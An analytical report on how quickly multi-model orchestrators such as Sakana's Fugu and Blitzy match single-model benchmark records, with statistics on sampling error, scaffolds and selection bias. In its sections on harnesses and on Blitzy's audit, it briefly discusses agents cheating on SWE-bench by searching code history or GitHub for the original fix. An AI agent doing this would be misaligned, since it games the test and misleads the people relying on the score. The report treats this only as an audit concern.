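Outsiders had a chance to match 22 single-model records on these tests: 13 on GPQA Diamond, seven on ARC-AGI-2, and one each on HumanEval and the Olympiad. The ARC-AGI-2 records include the 77.1% that Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The count excludes models that scored no higher at launch than an existing outside system, such as GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2. It also excludes GPT-6.2, which is too recent.

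| | Software tasks | Reasoning tests and HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model records | 8 | 22 |
| Matched by an outside system | 6 | 5 |
| Median catch-up time, when matched | 23 days | 70 days |
| Range of catch-up times | 7 to 154 days | 2 to 167 days |
| Median lead of outside systems | 20 days (11 leads) | about 62 days (4 leads) |

The five catch-up times are 2, 17, 70, 88 and 167 days, with a median of 70, if upper limits are treated as actual times. The 17-day figure runs from Gemini 3 Pro's release to ARC Prize's confirmation of Poetiq's score. Counting only to Poetiq's first announcement would shorten it to two days but wouldn't change the median.

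The threefold difference in the medians rests on only 11 cases. If we compare each of the five reasoning times with each of the six software times, the reasoning time is longer in 19 of the 30 pairs, whereas we would expect 15 by chance. Random variation would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The difference in lead durations is somewhat clearer, but chance would still produce one that large about one time in six.

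Outsiders also matched a much smaller share of the records on reasoning tests, 5 of 22 compared with 6 of 8 on software. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but nearly all of it comes from GPQA, where outsiders matched 1 record of 13. On the other reasoning tests they matched 4 of 9, which is too small a sample to show whether the rate differs from the one for software. The true count may also be higher than 4, because ARC Prize puts refinement systems in a separate category, so a late entry would not appear in its list of model results. Forecasters therefore have good reason to expect outsiders to overtake fewer records on GPQA, but not to assume that combined systems are generally slower to catch up on reasoning than on code.

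## What does the Sakana Fugu series show about catching up in 2026?

Most outside systems in the record have a single score and were not updated after newer models passed them. Sakana AI has kept retraining its orchestrator, Fugu, as new models came out. It opened a beta in April 2026 and released three versions of the stronger edition, Fugu Ultra, between June and September. Fugu is therefore the best available test of how fast one team can respond to new models. On GPQA Diamond, it scored above every model on sale from April until September. On SWE-bench Pro, the June version beat all the models it was known to call, but trailed Claude Fable 5, which it could not call, by more than six points. About 44 days after Fable 5's launch, Sakana announced that a newer version of Fugu had passed Fable 5 on most benchmarks.

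### How Fugu chooses a model

Fugu is a language model that sends requests to larger models, which Sakana calls workers. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the base version picks a worker without writing any text. As it reads the request, it produces a list of internal numbers called a hidden state. A small added layer, the selection head, turns that list into one score per worker, and the request goes to the worker that the scores favour. Sakana's earlier system, Trinity, also gave each chosen model a role as thinker, worker or verifier. Sakana dropped these roles in Fugu to save time.

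Sakana trained the selection head in two stages. It began with questions that have known answers, had every worker try each one several times, and recorded the success rates. If worker *j* succeeds at an average rate *r*ⱼ on a question, its target share of the choice is

exp(*r*ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*r*ₖ/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the best worker is favoured. Suppose three workers succeed 90%, 80% and 10% of the time and τ is 0.2. Their target shares are then 62%, 37% and 1%. Fugu learns from these that the second worker is nearly as good as the first, which it couldn't learn from the winner's name alone.

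The second stage used whole coding jobs from tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Sakana knew only whether each job had succeeded, not which choices had helped, so it used an evolutionary search. This method creates many versions of Fugu with slightly different parameters, runs each on complete jobs, and blends the most successful ones into the starting point for the next round. This stage can pick up differences between models that question-and-answer tests miss, such as that some plan well but are unreliable at editing files.

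Fugu chooses a model at each step of a coding task, so it can switch models partway through. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.5 set up the files and began to merge two versions of a program. When the merge failed, Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which found that neither version contained the rule the task needed and worked out the rule from scratch. Each GPQA Diamond question has only one step, so the base version of Fugu just routes the question to one model.

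### How Fugu Ultra plans a team's work

Fugu Ultra builds on another Sakana system, the Conductor, and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction in ordinary language, the number of the worker that should carry it out, and a list of the earlier results that worker may read.

One question from Humanity's Last Exam concerned a battle in the computer game Heroes of Might & Magic III. Ultra had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answer independently, then gave both answers to a second copy of Gemini. The first Gemini got a defence value wrong and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule, but the second Gemini combined the correct parts into a correct answer. For a mathematics question, Ultra had GPT-5.5 combine the answers instead.

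Sakana trained Ultra by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher reward. A plan earns 0 if the software can't read it, 0.5 if it runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. Ultra writes several plans for each question, and training adjusts each plan's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, their adjusted rewards are about +0.9, +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5.

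The access lists also keep the workers from copying each other. Without this separation, the first agent to act set the direction for all the others, a problem Sakana calls orchestration collapse. Each agent sees only its own actions and whatever the access list allows. Agents can also read the records of earlier plans in the same conversation, so they don't search for the same files again.

A SWE-bench Pro task from Teleport, a program that controls access to servers, shows why a fresh start can help. Users got an error when they added a second device for one-time passwords. Opus 4.8 traced the problem through the server code but didn't find the cause. Ultra then had GPT-5.5 start over, and GPT-5.5 found the fault in the user's program, where two processes were interfering with each other. Opus 4.8 used that finding to write the fix.

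### The four releases

Sakana AI's beta announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, compared Fugu Ultra with the leading models of early spring. The first full version followed on 22 June, and *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* introduced an update in late July. *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) presented the current version on 11 September, along with a cheaper model, Fugu Max.

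| Release | Pool | Ultra's scores | Single models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, beta | members not listed | GPQA Diamond 95.1%, LiveCodeBench 93.2%, SWE-bench Pro 54.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 22 June, v1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others | GPQA Diamond 95.5%, LiveCodeBench 93.2%, SWE-bench Pro 73.7%, Terminal-Bench 2.1 82.1%, Humanity's Last Exam 50.0% | the three named pool members, Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos Preview |
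| Late July, v1.1 | "latest frontier models", without Fable 5 | up to 7.9 points above v1 | Fable 5 and others |
| 11 September, v2 | open and specialised models, without Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra | DeepSWE 74.3%, Chartography 48.3% | Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and others |

Better worker models explain most of Fugu Ultra's improvement on SWE-bench Pro. Ultra gained 19.5 points between April and June, while the best single model score in Sakana's comparison rose 15.8 points, from 53.4% to 69.2%. Ultra's lead over the best single model therefore grew from 0.8 to 4.5 points. However, OpenAI had published a score of 57.7% for GPT-5.4, which was higher than the score in Sakana's April comparison and higher than the beta's 54.2%.

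In June, Ultra beat the best named member of its pool on seven of 11 benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. The median lead was 1.2 points. The largest leads were in coding, at 4.7 points on LiveCodeBench, 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro and 3.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Ultra lost on both long-text benchmarks.

The base version's results were more uneven. It scored 59.0% on SWE-bench Pro, although its pool included Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% alone. Sending every task to Opus 4.8 would probably have worked better. On GPQA Diamond, the base version and Ultra both scored 95.5%, so Ultra's more elaborate plans did no better there than the base version's method of choosing one model per question.

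Sakana changed most of its benchmarks in September, which makes progress since June hard to measure. Ultra v2 was best or joint best on five of the eight September tests, but none of those five was among the 11 used in June. One of them, SWEFish, is Sakana's internal coding test.

### How long each response took

| Single model | Date | Fugu release | Days later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | beta | 41 to 70 | ahead on GPQA Diamond, 95.1% to 94.3% |
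| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Ultra v1 | 25 | ahead on SWE-bench Pro, 73.7% to 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Ultra v1 | 13 | behind on SWE-bench Pro, 73.7% to 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Ultra v1.1 | about 44 | ahead on most benchmarks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | Ultra v2 | 9 | no direct scores in the announcement's text |

GPQA Diamond is the clearest case of overtaking. The Fugu beta beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's record within 70 days, while CollectivIQ took 167. No developer reported a higher score than the beta's for a single model until GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the lead over single models lasted at least four months. The lead was small, though. In Vals AI's own test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.45%, the same as Ultra v1 after rounding.

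Fable 5 made little difference on this benchmark. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives a score of 94% for Fable 5's generation, which is lower than the Fugu beta had scored before Fable 5 existed. Ultra v1's higher score 13 days after Fable 5's launch therefore doesn't count as catching up in that time.

Whether Ultra v1 took the lead on SWE-bench Pro in June depends on whether withdrawn models count. Ultra v1 beat Opus 4.8 after 25 days, but Fable 5 had already broken Opus 4.8's record. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 under the US export order by the time Ultra v1 appeared, so Opus 4.8 was again the best model on sale. Sakana could therefore accurately report the best score among publicly accessible models while trailing the frontier by 6.6 points.

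*Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* reports that Ultra v1 was ahead of Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and LiveCodeBench. The Terminal-Bench lead was short because GPT-5.6 arrived on 9 July, 17 days after Ultra v1, and scored 88.8% as a single model.

Ultra v1.1 probably had the best claim to have caught Fable 5, but the largest gain Sakana stated was 7.9 points. V1.1 needed more than 6.6 points to pass Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, and Sakana singled out two other benchmarks, ProgramBench and Terminal-Bench 2.1, for especially strong results. Even a 7.9-point gain on Terminal-Bench would have brought v1.1 to only 90.0%, barely above GPT-5.6 alone and below the 91.9% that OpenAI's four-agent setting scored. Beating Fable 5 in late July was therefore no longer enough to lead every benchmark.

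The text of the September announcement of Ultra v2 gives rival scores only for Chartography, a test of reading charts. Ultra v2 scored 48.3%, compared with 29.5% for Fable 5 and 27.3% for Opus 5. This is the widest lead over a named frontier model in the series, but it came 94 days after Fable 5 launched. If GPT-6 Astra was also behind v2 on some of the other tests, Sakana matched it on those within nine days, without having it in the pool. The same would hold for Fable 5.1, which was out by 11 September.

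As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether any orchestrator has passed Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Ultra v2 was still Sakana AI's current version on 24 November, according to its product page, *Sakana Fugu*. GPT-6.2's first ARC-AGI results date from 17 November, only 18 days before 5 December, so a new version of Fugu would probably not have been ready by then. Both cases are better treated as unfinished than as failures to catch up.

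### Does adding a new model take two weeks?

Sakana expects to spend about two weeks training and testing an updated Fugu when a new frontier model becomes public. Some of that work is necessary because the selection head has one output per worker. Sakana has to add an output for the new model and measure how often that model succeeds on the training questions. Ultra also has to learn when to use it.

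The two-week figure fits the September release of Ultra v2, which came 14 days after its training cutoff of 28 August. But customers usually wait longer, because Sakana doesn't release an update for every new model. When Ultra v1 came out, Opus 4.8 had been available for 25 days and GPT-5.5 for 60. The gap between Ultra versions then grew from about a month to seven weeks, and by 24 November, Ultra v2 had been out for 74 days with no successor.

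GPT-6 Astra is the clearest exception to the two-week estimate. It was released five days after the training cutoff, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a launch that started with selected organisations and reached other customers over the following days. This explains its absence from Ultra v2 in September. But on 24 November, 83 days after its release, it was still not in Ultra's pool, and neither was Fable 5 after 168 days.

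Cost may be one reason some models are missing from Ultra v2. It charges a fixed $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and Sakana compares it with models that cost three to five times as much per token. If the missing models are among those, Sakana could lose money whenever Ultra relied on them. Sakana also advertises independence from particular proprietary models, so it may have left them out deliberately. A reasonable forecast would allow at least two weeks for a prepared team and one to two months for a typical public update.

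### What happens when the strongest models are missing

An orchestrator can score higher or lower than the best model in its pool. In the June results on SWE-bench Pro, Fugu Ultra scored 4.5 points above Opus 4.8, while the base version, which had access to the same model, scored 10.2 points below it. These results contradict both sides of an argument that started with Fugu's launch. 新智元's *Fable平替登顶真相* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, reports that one side thinks an orchestrator can't score higher than its strongest model, and the other thinks it can't score lower.

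The outlet's headline, that Fugu hired Opus instead of defeating it, is a fair description of the system because Sakana depends on other companies for most of Fugu's ability.

Access to Fable 5 would probably have raised Ultra v1's SWE-bench Pro score more than orchestration did in June. Opus 4.8, the best model in Ultra v1's pool, failed 30.8% of the tasks and Ultra v1 failed 26.3%, so orchestration removed about 15% of Opus 4.8's failures. If it had removed the same share of Fable 5's failures, Ultra v1 would have scored about 83%, nearly ten points more than it did. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be lower because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would have been much weaker partners for Fable 5 than they were for each other.

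A good substitute can close part of this gap. Sakana does not list Claude Opus 5 among the models excluded from Ultra v2, so it may be in the pool. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* puts it within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding test, at half the cost per task. A system with access to Opus 5 could therefore match Fable 5 on many coding tasks without gaining much from combining models. Access to Opus 5 can't explain the Chartography result, though, because Opus 5 scored even lower than Fable 5 on that test. Ultra v2 may have used a specialised model for charts, or its worker models may have checked each other's readings.

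Sakana promotes Fugu as protection against losing access to any one supplier, since it can send work to another company's model if one is withdrawn. But the best-known worker models in June all came from American companies, and The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) points out that Fugu's pool of models would shrink if several of those companies restricted access together. *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* reports that the US government also moved to restrict GPT-5.6.

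Sakana has since added more open models, which anyone can download and run, and plans to build a large model of its own, called Sawara. Its chief executive, David Ha, said work on Sawara would begin in November and a small version should follow in early 2027, according to Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*. Ha argued that security-sensitive users can't take access to American and Chinese models for granted.

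### What early users found

People who tried Ultra v1 were less impressed than its benchmark scores would suggest. Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, wrote that it was "incredibly slow" and took 30 minutes on coding tests such as interactive 3D scenes. He called the results fine but said they didn't match Fable 5 in real use. Another user used up the $20 plan's entire five-hour allowance with a single request. That user also said that a 3D game Ultra made was worse than GPT-5.5's and took seven or eight rounds of fixes to run.

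Developers on Hacker News complained that the $200 monthly plan gave them less than three hours of use a week. They were happier with Fugu's code reviews, which they found about as good as those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Hamel Husain, another user, also thought it was good at reviews but weaker at building user interfaces for websites and apps. A review can include every fault that any of the models finds, but a game or website needs one consistent design, which may be harder to produce when several models share the work.

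In one test, however, Ultra was faster and cheaper than Opus 4.8. Mark Santos had each build a copy of the game Crossy Road. Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, partly because it got stuck twice in a loop of repeated attempts. Santos still preferred the game Opus 4.8 made.

These trials were few, most involved visual programming tasks, and all used the June version. Sakana's own open-ended tests favoured Ultra. In one, models wrote programs to find the reading order of characters scattered across old Japanese letters. Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1 on 25 pages, and the best single model's scored 0.642. In another, agents spent about 14 hours improving the training of a small language model. Ultra finished first by less than 0.1%, which is smaller than the variation between its own runs.

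Token use is harder to judge, because Sakana publishes prices per token but not the average number of tokens Ultra uses on each benchmark task. Sakana's SWE-bench Pro test allowed up to 1,000 turns per task, so Ultra could in effect take as many steps as it needed without losing points. The score doesn't reflect how long users wait, which in Mollick's case was half an hour for an answer.

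## How much of a reported lead remains in a fair comparison?

In June, Fugu Ultra scored 1.2 points above the best model in its pool on GPQA Diamond and 4.5 points above it on SWE-bench Pro. The GPQA lead is too small to distinguish from chance. The SWE-bench Pro lead is probably real, but changing the harness can move a single model's score by more than 4.5 points. When researchers give teams and single agents the same computing budget, most of the teams' advantage disappears. Companies also mostly announce favorable results, which inflates the leads they report.

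### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its authors could have asked, so a score depends partly on which ones they chose. Suppose a system can answer a share *p* of all such questions. On a random question it scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of that is the standard error:

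√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true value. The standard error is 1.5 points for Ultra's 95.5% on 198 GPQA questions and 1.6 points for its 73.7% on 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks.

The other system's score is uncertain too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference between two separately tested systems as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). On GPQA Diamond this is 2.2 points, nearly twice Ultra's 1.2-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that lead over half the time. On SWE-bench Pro the standard error is 2.4 points, and equally good systems would differ by 4.5 points or more about 6% of the time.

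That calculation ignores the fact that both systems worked on the same tasks. Most tasks are easy for both or hard for both, and these tell us nothing about which system is better. Only the tasks that exactly one of them solves affect the lead. Suppose Ultra solved 91 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 missed, and Opus 4.8 solved 58 that Ultra missed. The lead is still 33 tasks, or 4.5 points, but its standard error is now

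√(91 + 58 − 33²/731) / 731 ≈ 1.7 points.

A lead or deficit that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This paired test needs both systems' results for every task. Sakana AI took its rivals' SWE-bench Pro scores from their developers, so it had only the totals and could not run the test.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one score. By this rule of thumb, only three of the eleven outside systems in the SWE-bench record with a dated lead over the best model on sale led by more than two standard errors: CodeStory's Midwit, W&B Programmer and Blitzy. The other eight led by 0.9 to 4.0 points.

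For forecasters who only want to know whether a lead would survive a second run on the same tasks, the randomness of the models matters but the choice of tasks doesn't. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs on SWE-bench Verified for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The open model Devstral 2, for example, averaged 63.5% in a minimal scaffold, with runs from 61.8% to 65.0%.

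Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words did not help, because small numerical differences in the computation still changed a word early in the run, and the agent then took a different path. A lead of one or two points could easily reverse in a rerun. Averaging several runs makes a comparison more reliable, up to a point. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Averaging four runs then halves the variance of a score compared with a single run, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

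### Equal computing budgets

Most outside systems use far more computing power than the single models they beat. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed that advantage by giving single models and teams the same limit on "thinking tokens", the tokens used for reasoning before the final answer. A team had to divide its limit among its members. The questions came from MuSiQue and a similar benchmark, FRAMES, and each required several facts to answer.

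Tran and Kiela tested five team designs with two versions of Gemini 2.5, a Qwen3 model and a DeepSeek model. In one design, a planner gives ordered steps to a series of workers, and in another, agents debate. The "ensemble" design is closest to the systems that set records on SWE-bench, because several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The table shows average accuracy over all models and both benchmarks.

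| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Best team design | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | debate, 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | debate, 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | debate, 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | debate, 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | debate, 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | specialised roles, 42.3% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, neither kind of system can do much reasoning. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over the best team fell from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. Over that range, the single agent gained less than a point, while the ensemble gained almost nine. This suggests that teams can still benefit from extra computing after a single agent has stopped improving, which is roughly the situation of a company trying to set a record.

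The strongest model also did slightly better in teams at the highest limit. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.9% as an ensemble and 69.2% alone. Tran and Kiela treat gaps of this size as ties.

Under the same 1,000-token limit on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 260 visible thinking tokens per question when working alone and about 530 as a planner with a series of workers. The team still did worse. Of 1,175 questions, the single agent solved 124 that the team missed, and the team solved 72 that the single agent missed, a difference of 4.4 percentage points with a paired standard error of 1.2. When the team lost, it had often considered many more people and places than necessary and drifted away from the question.

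Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that a team's members write from *C*. Because the team derives *M* from *C*, the messages can't contain any information about *Y* that *C* lacks. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

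where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It follows that the lowest possible error rate is at least as good with *C* as with *M*. Whatever rule the last agent uses to turn the messages into an answer, somebody with the full context could write the same messages and then apply the same rule.

The proof assumes a model that makes perfect use of its context. In the number puzzle Game24, the four given numbers contain everything needed to find a solution, so such a model would never fail, but real models often do. The inequality therefore doesn't limit how much a real model can gain from searching, checking and trying again.

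It also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside *C*. Tran and Kiela's teams meet this condition because they are copies of one model without tools. A team like Fugu doesn't, because a message from Gemini may contain a fact that GPT-5.5 didn't learn in training.

To test the first assumption, Tran and Kiela damaged the context. When they masked 70% of its tokens or replaced them with random ones, the planner's team beat the single agent. The single agent was ahead at 30% damage and when they added irrelevant sentences. The study has no coding tasks, but a long coding session full of misleading error messages may resemble the heavily damaged context. This could be one reason outside systems have done well on SWE-bench.

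Other equal-budget evidence is mixed but mostly unfavourable to teams. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, teams scored slightly below single agents on SWE-bench Verified. *PACE* (2026) pools results from several studies, and in one set of 107 comparisons with known costs, teams beat a single answer 42% of the time and a plain vote over one model's answers 25% of the time. The 25% figure slightly understates teams' performance, because the vote's score was the best of several reported ones. In another study, debate beat a plain vote by 1.3 points at similar cost, and a method that passes several models' drafts to other models beat the vote by 2.7 points. These studies suggest that a team's lead at equal budgets is usually between −4 and +3 points.

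In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) retested three agents on HumanEval, including Reflexion, which had overtaken GPT-4 there in 2023, and compared them with much simpler methods. One method just asked the model again, up to five times, if its program failed the example tests, with a little more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Reflexion cost over 50% more than this method, and another agent, LATS, cost over 50 times as much.

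Reflexion did overtake GPT-4, but a fair comparison suggests that most of the gain came from having tests and more than one attempt, and that the written self-criticism added little. HumanEval makes it easy to retry against tests because a system can see example tests for each problem. SWE-bench hides its tests, and Kapoor and colleagues say planning and reflection may be more useful there.

### The harness

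The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested several models on SWE-bench Pro with the same plain command-line harness, Terminus-2, and tested OpenAI's models again with OpenAI's harness, Codex. The table, from CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, also gives the developers' own scores.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
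| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 beats Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' scores but loses by 6.2 points with Terminus-2. This 10.5-point swing between two single models is larger than the lead of any outside system in the SWE-bench record after January 2025. Some of the swing may be chance, and the developers' test conditions probably differed in other ways too.

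One such condition is whether an agent can look up the answer. Agents with a command line can search a codebase's later history for the original fix or download it from GitHub. CAIS collected runs in which agents did this, then hid the history and blocked GitHub. Sakana AI tested Fugu Ultra with mini-SWE-agent, which also gives an agent a command line, but mentions neither precaution in its description of the SWE-bench Pro test. This omission is a reason not to treat Ultra's 73.7% and Anthropic's 69.2% for Opus 4.8 as results from one experiment, though it isn't evidence that Ultra looked up answers, and Sakana got consistent results with a second harness.

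A model's score can change even when the same group tests it again. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested its main models. Their scores improved significantly, according to the change log on Epoch's SWE-bench page. Epoch's default chart now leaves out the older results, because mixing old and new results would show progress that came from the software around the models.

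In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tests of coding, web browsing and scientific work. Most tests use both a general scaffold and one designed for that benchmark. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that progress in AI models takes about two years to cut prices that much.

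Gundlach and colleagues also found that, when predicting accuracy from the benchmark and the cost, adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. They converted each accuracy *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives more weight to gains near 100%. On this scale, going from 94% to 95% counts for almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The benchmark and the cost alone explained about 52% of the variation in the converted values.

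How much scaffolds matter relative to models depends on which of each the leaderboard includes, so this result doesn't show that scaffolds matter more in general. A weak general scaffold, for example, would make the specialised ones look better. Most specialised scaffolds also appear on just one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate their effect from the benchmark's. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some may work well only on the benchmark they were designed for.

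The finding on cost is easier to trust because other work supports it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study called HarnessTax, in which the harness affected cost far more than success. But the best combination in that study succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts at a sample of SWE-bench Lite tasks, so the success rate had little room to rise.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured the effect on accuracy more directly in a preregistered experiment. It tested five models on 139 of GAIA's public assistant tasks, taken from the easier two of the benchmark's three levels. The models worked in three scaffolds: a plain single-agent loop; a team with a planner, an actor and a rater; and a planner followed by an executor. On the harder of the two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6.

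The 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault. Counting those as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. The plain loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so some of the gap may come from the tool. The team beat the plain loop on the harder tasks with Claude models but not with GPT-5.5 or Gemini, so a team's lead with one model is weak evidence that it would lead with another.

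On coding benchmarks, changing a model's harness often seems to shift its score by 3 to 10 points, and the effect can be larger for weak models or poor harnesses. Starace cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little set-up effort and 62.2% with a lot. When an outside system beats a model run in a minimal harness, a better harness may therefore explain the whole lead. Agyn's lead over GPT-5, for example, nearly vanished when GPT-5 ran in OpenHands instead of a minimal harness.

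### Who gets announced

Suppose ten equally good systems each run a benchmark once, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is within the range Bjarnason and colleagues measured. On average, the highest score will be 2.3 points above what the systems would average over many runs. A company that runs its own system ten times and publishes the best result gains the same advantage. Most leads on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, when dozens of teams were submitting, were about that large.

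Single models benefit from selection too. The frontier single model is the highest scorer among many, and its developer may have tried several settings before publishing. Whether the bias favours teams or single models depends on how many attempts each side made, which companies rarely disclose.

Companies also choose which benchmarks to report. In its June results, Fugu Ultra won seven tests, lost three and tied one against whichever named model in its pool scored best on that test. If Ultra were exactly as good as the best model on every test, it would still win at least seven of the ten decided tests about one time in six. Matching the best model on every test is already an achievement, because the best model was not always the same one. But the count is weak evidence that Ultra did better than a user who knew which model to pick for each benchmark, and weaker still if Sakana chose the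 tests after seeing some results.

Selection can also hide successes. Blitzy (2025) announced a score of 86.8% on SWE-bench Verified in September 2025, 10 points above the previous best, but the public leaderboard does not accept scores from closed-source agents. The company's newsletter, The Blitzy Blitz, later reported a score of 84.95% on SWE-bench Pro, 4.15 points above the next best. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%.

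Without Blitzy's two results, outsiders had matched six of the eight records set by models on sale on software tasks. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro. With Blitzy included, Opus 4.5's score no longer counts as a record, because Blitzy was already ahead when that model launched. Blitzy has also passed Fable 5, so outsiders have matched every remaining record.

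### The audit of Blitzy

Blitzy paid Quesma to check its first SWE-bench Pro score, the 66.5% from spring 2026. *Compare harnesses, not models*, by Migdał and Grabowski, describes the work, which was closer to an audit than an independent test. Quesma reviewed the environment in which Blitzy ran its system and required changes before approving the run. Blitzy then sent Quesma its patches and the full logs of its agents' actions.

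Quesma reran the patches and searched the logs for signs of cheating, such as web searches, access to forbidden parts of the code history, or references to earlier runs. It also looked for patches suspiciously close to the original fix. It found only harmless irregularities and confirmed the score.

The audit is good evidence that Blitzy's patches pass the tests and that its agents didn't copy the answers. It is weaker evidence that Blitzy would score 66.5% again, because Quesma reran the finished patches rather than having the system solve the tasks again. The audit also didn't equalise the amount of computing each system used. Blitzy's agents study a codebase before they write anything, which can take hours or days on a customer's project. According to Quesma, every other score in its April ranking was self-reported, so the audit checked only Blitzy's side of the comparison.

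Migdał and Grabowski also ran GPT-5.4 on some of the hardest tasks that Blitzy had solved, and examined nine that GPT-5.4 failed. In most of them, GPT-5.4 had the right general approach but got details wrong, which they attribute to a lack of final checking. Such checking is plausibly what Blitzy's extra agents add. But these nine tasks were chosen because Blitzy solved them and GPT-5.4 didn't, so they can't show how large Blitzy's advantage is. A similar search would also find tasks with the opposite result.

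Blitzy's 8.8-point lead over GPT-5.4 is nevertheless one of the strongest reported. It is almost five standard errors by Wang's rule, and it is measured against OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4, which was seven points higher than the one CAIS got with a plain harness. Extra computing is the most likely explanation for much of the lead.

### Whether passing the tests means success

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, may reject a patch even if it passes every hidden test. In March 2026, the AI evaluator METR reported on a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the reviewers did not know who or what had written each one.

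METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of tasks, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 points lower than scores based on the tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the problem.

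The models had no chance to respond to maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. METR didn't test teams, so its results don't show whether a team's lead would grow or shrink under human review. If maintainers rejected half of each system's passing patches, a lead of 4.5 points would shrink to about 2.3. A team with a reviewing agent might keep more of its lead, since a reviewer can catch poor style as well as errors, but a system that selects patches only by running tests would not have this advantage.

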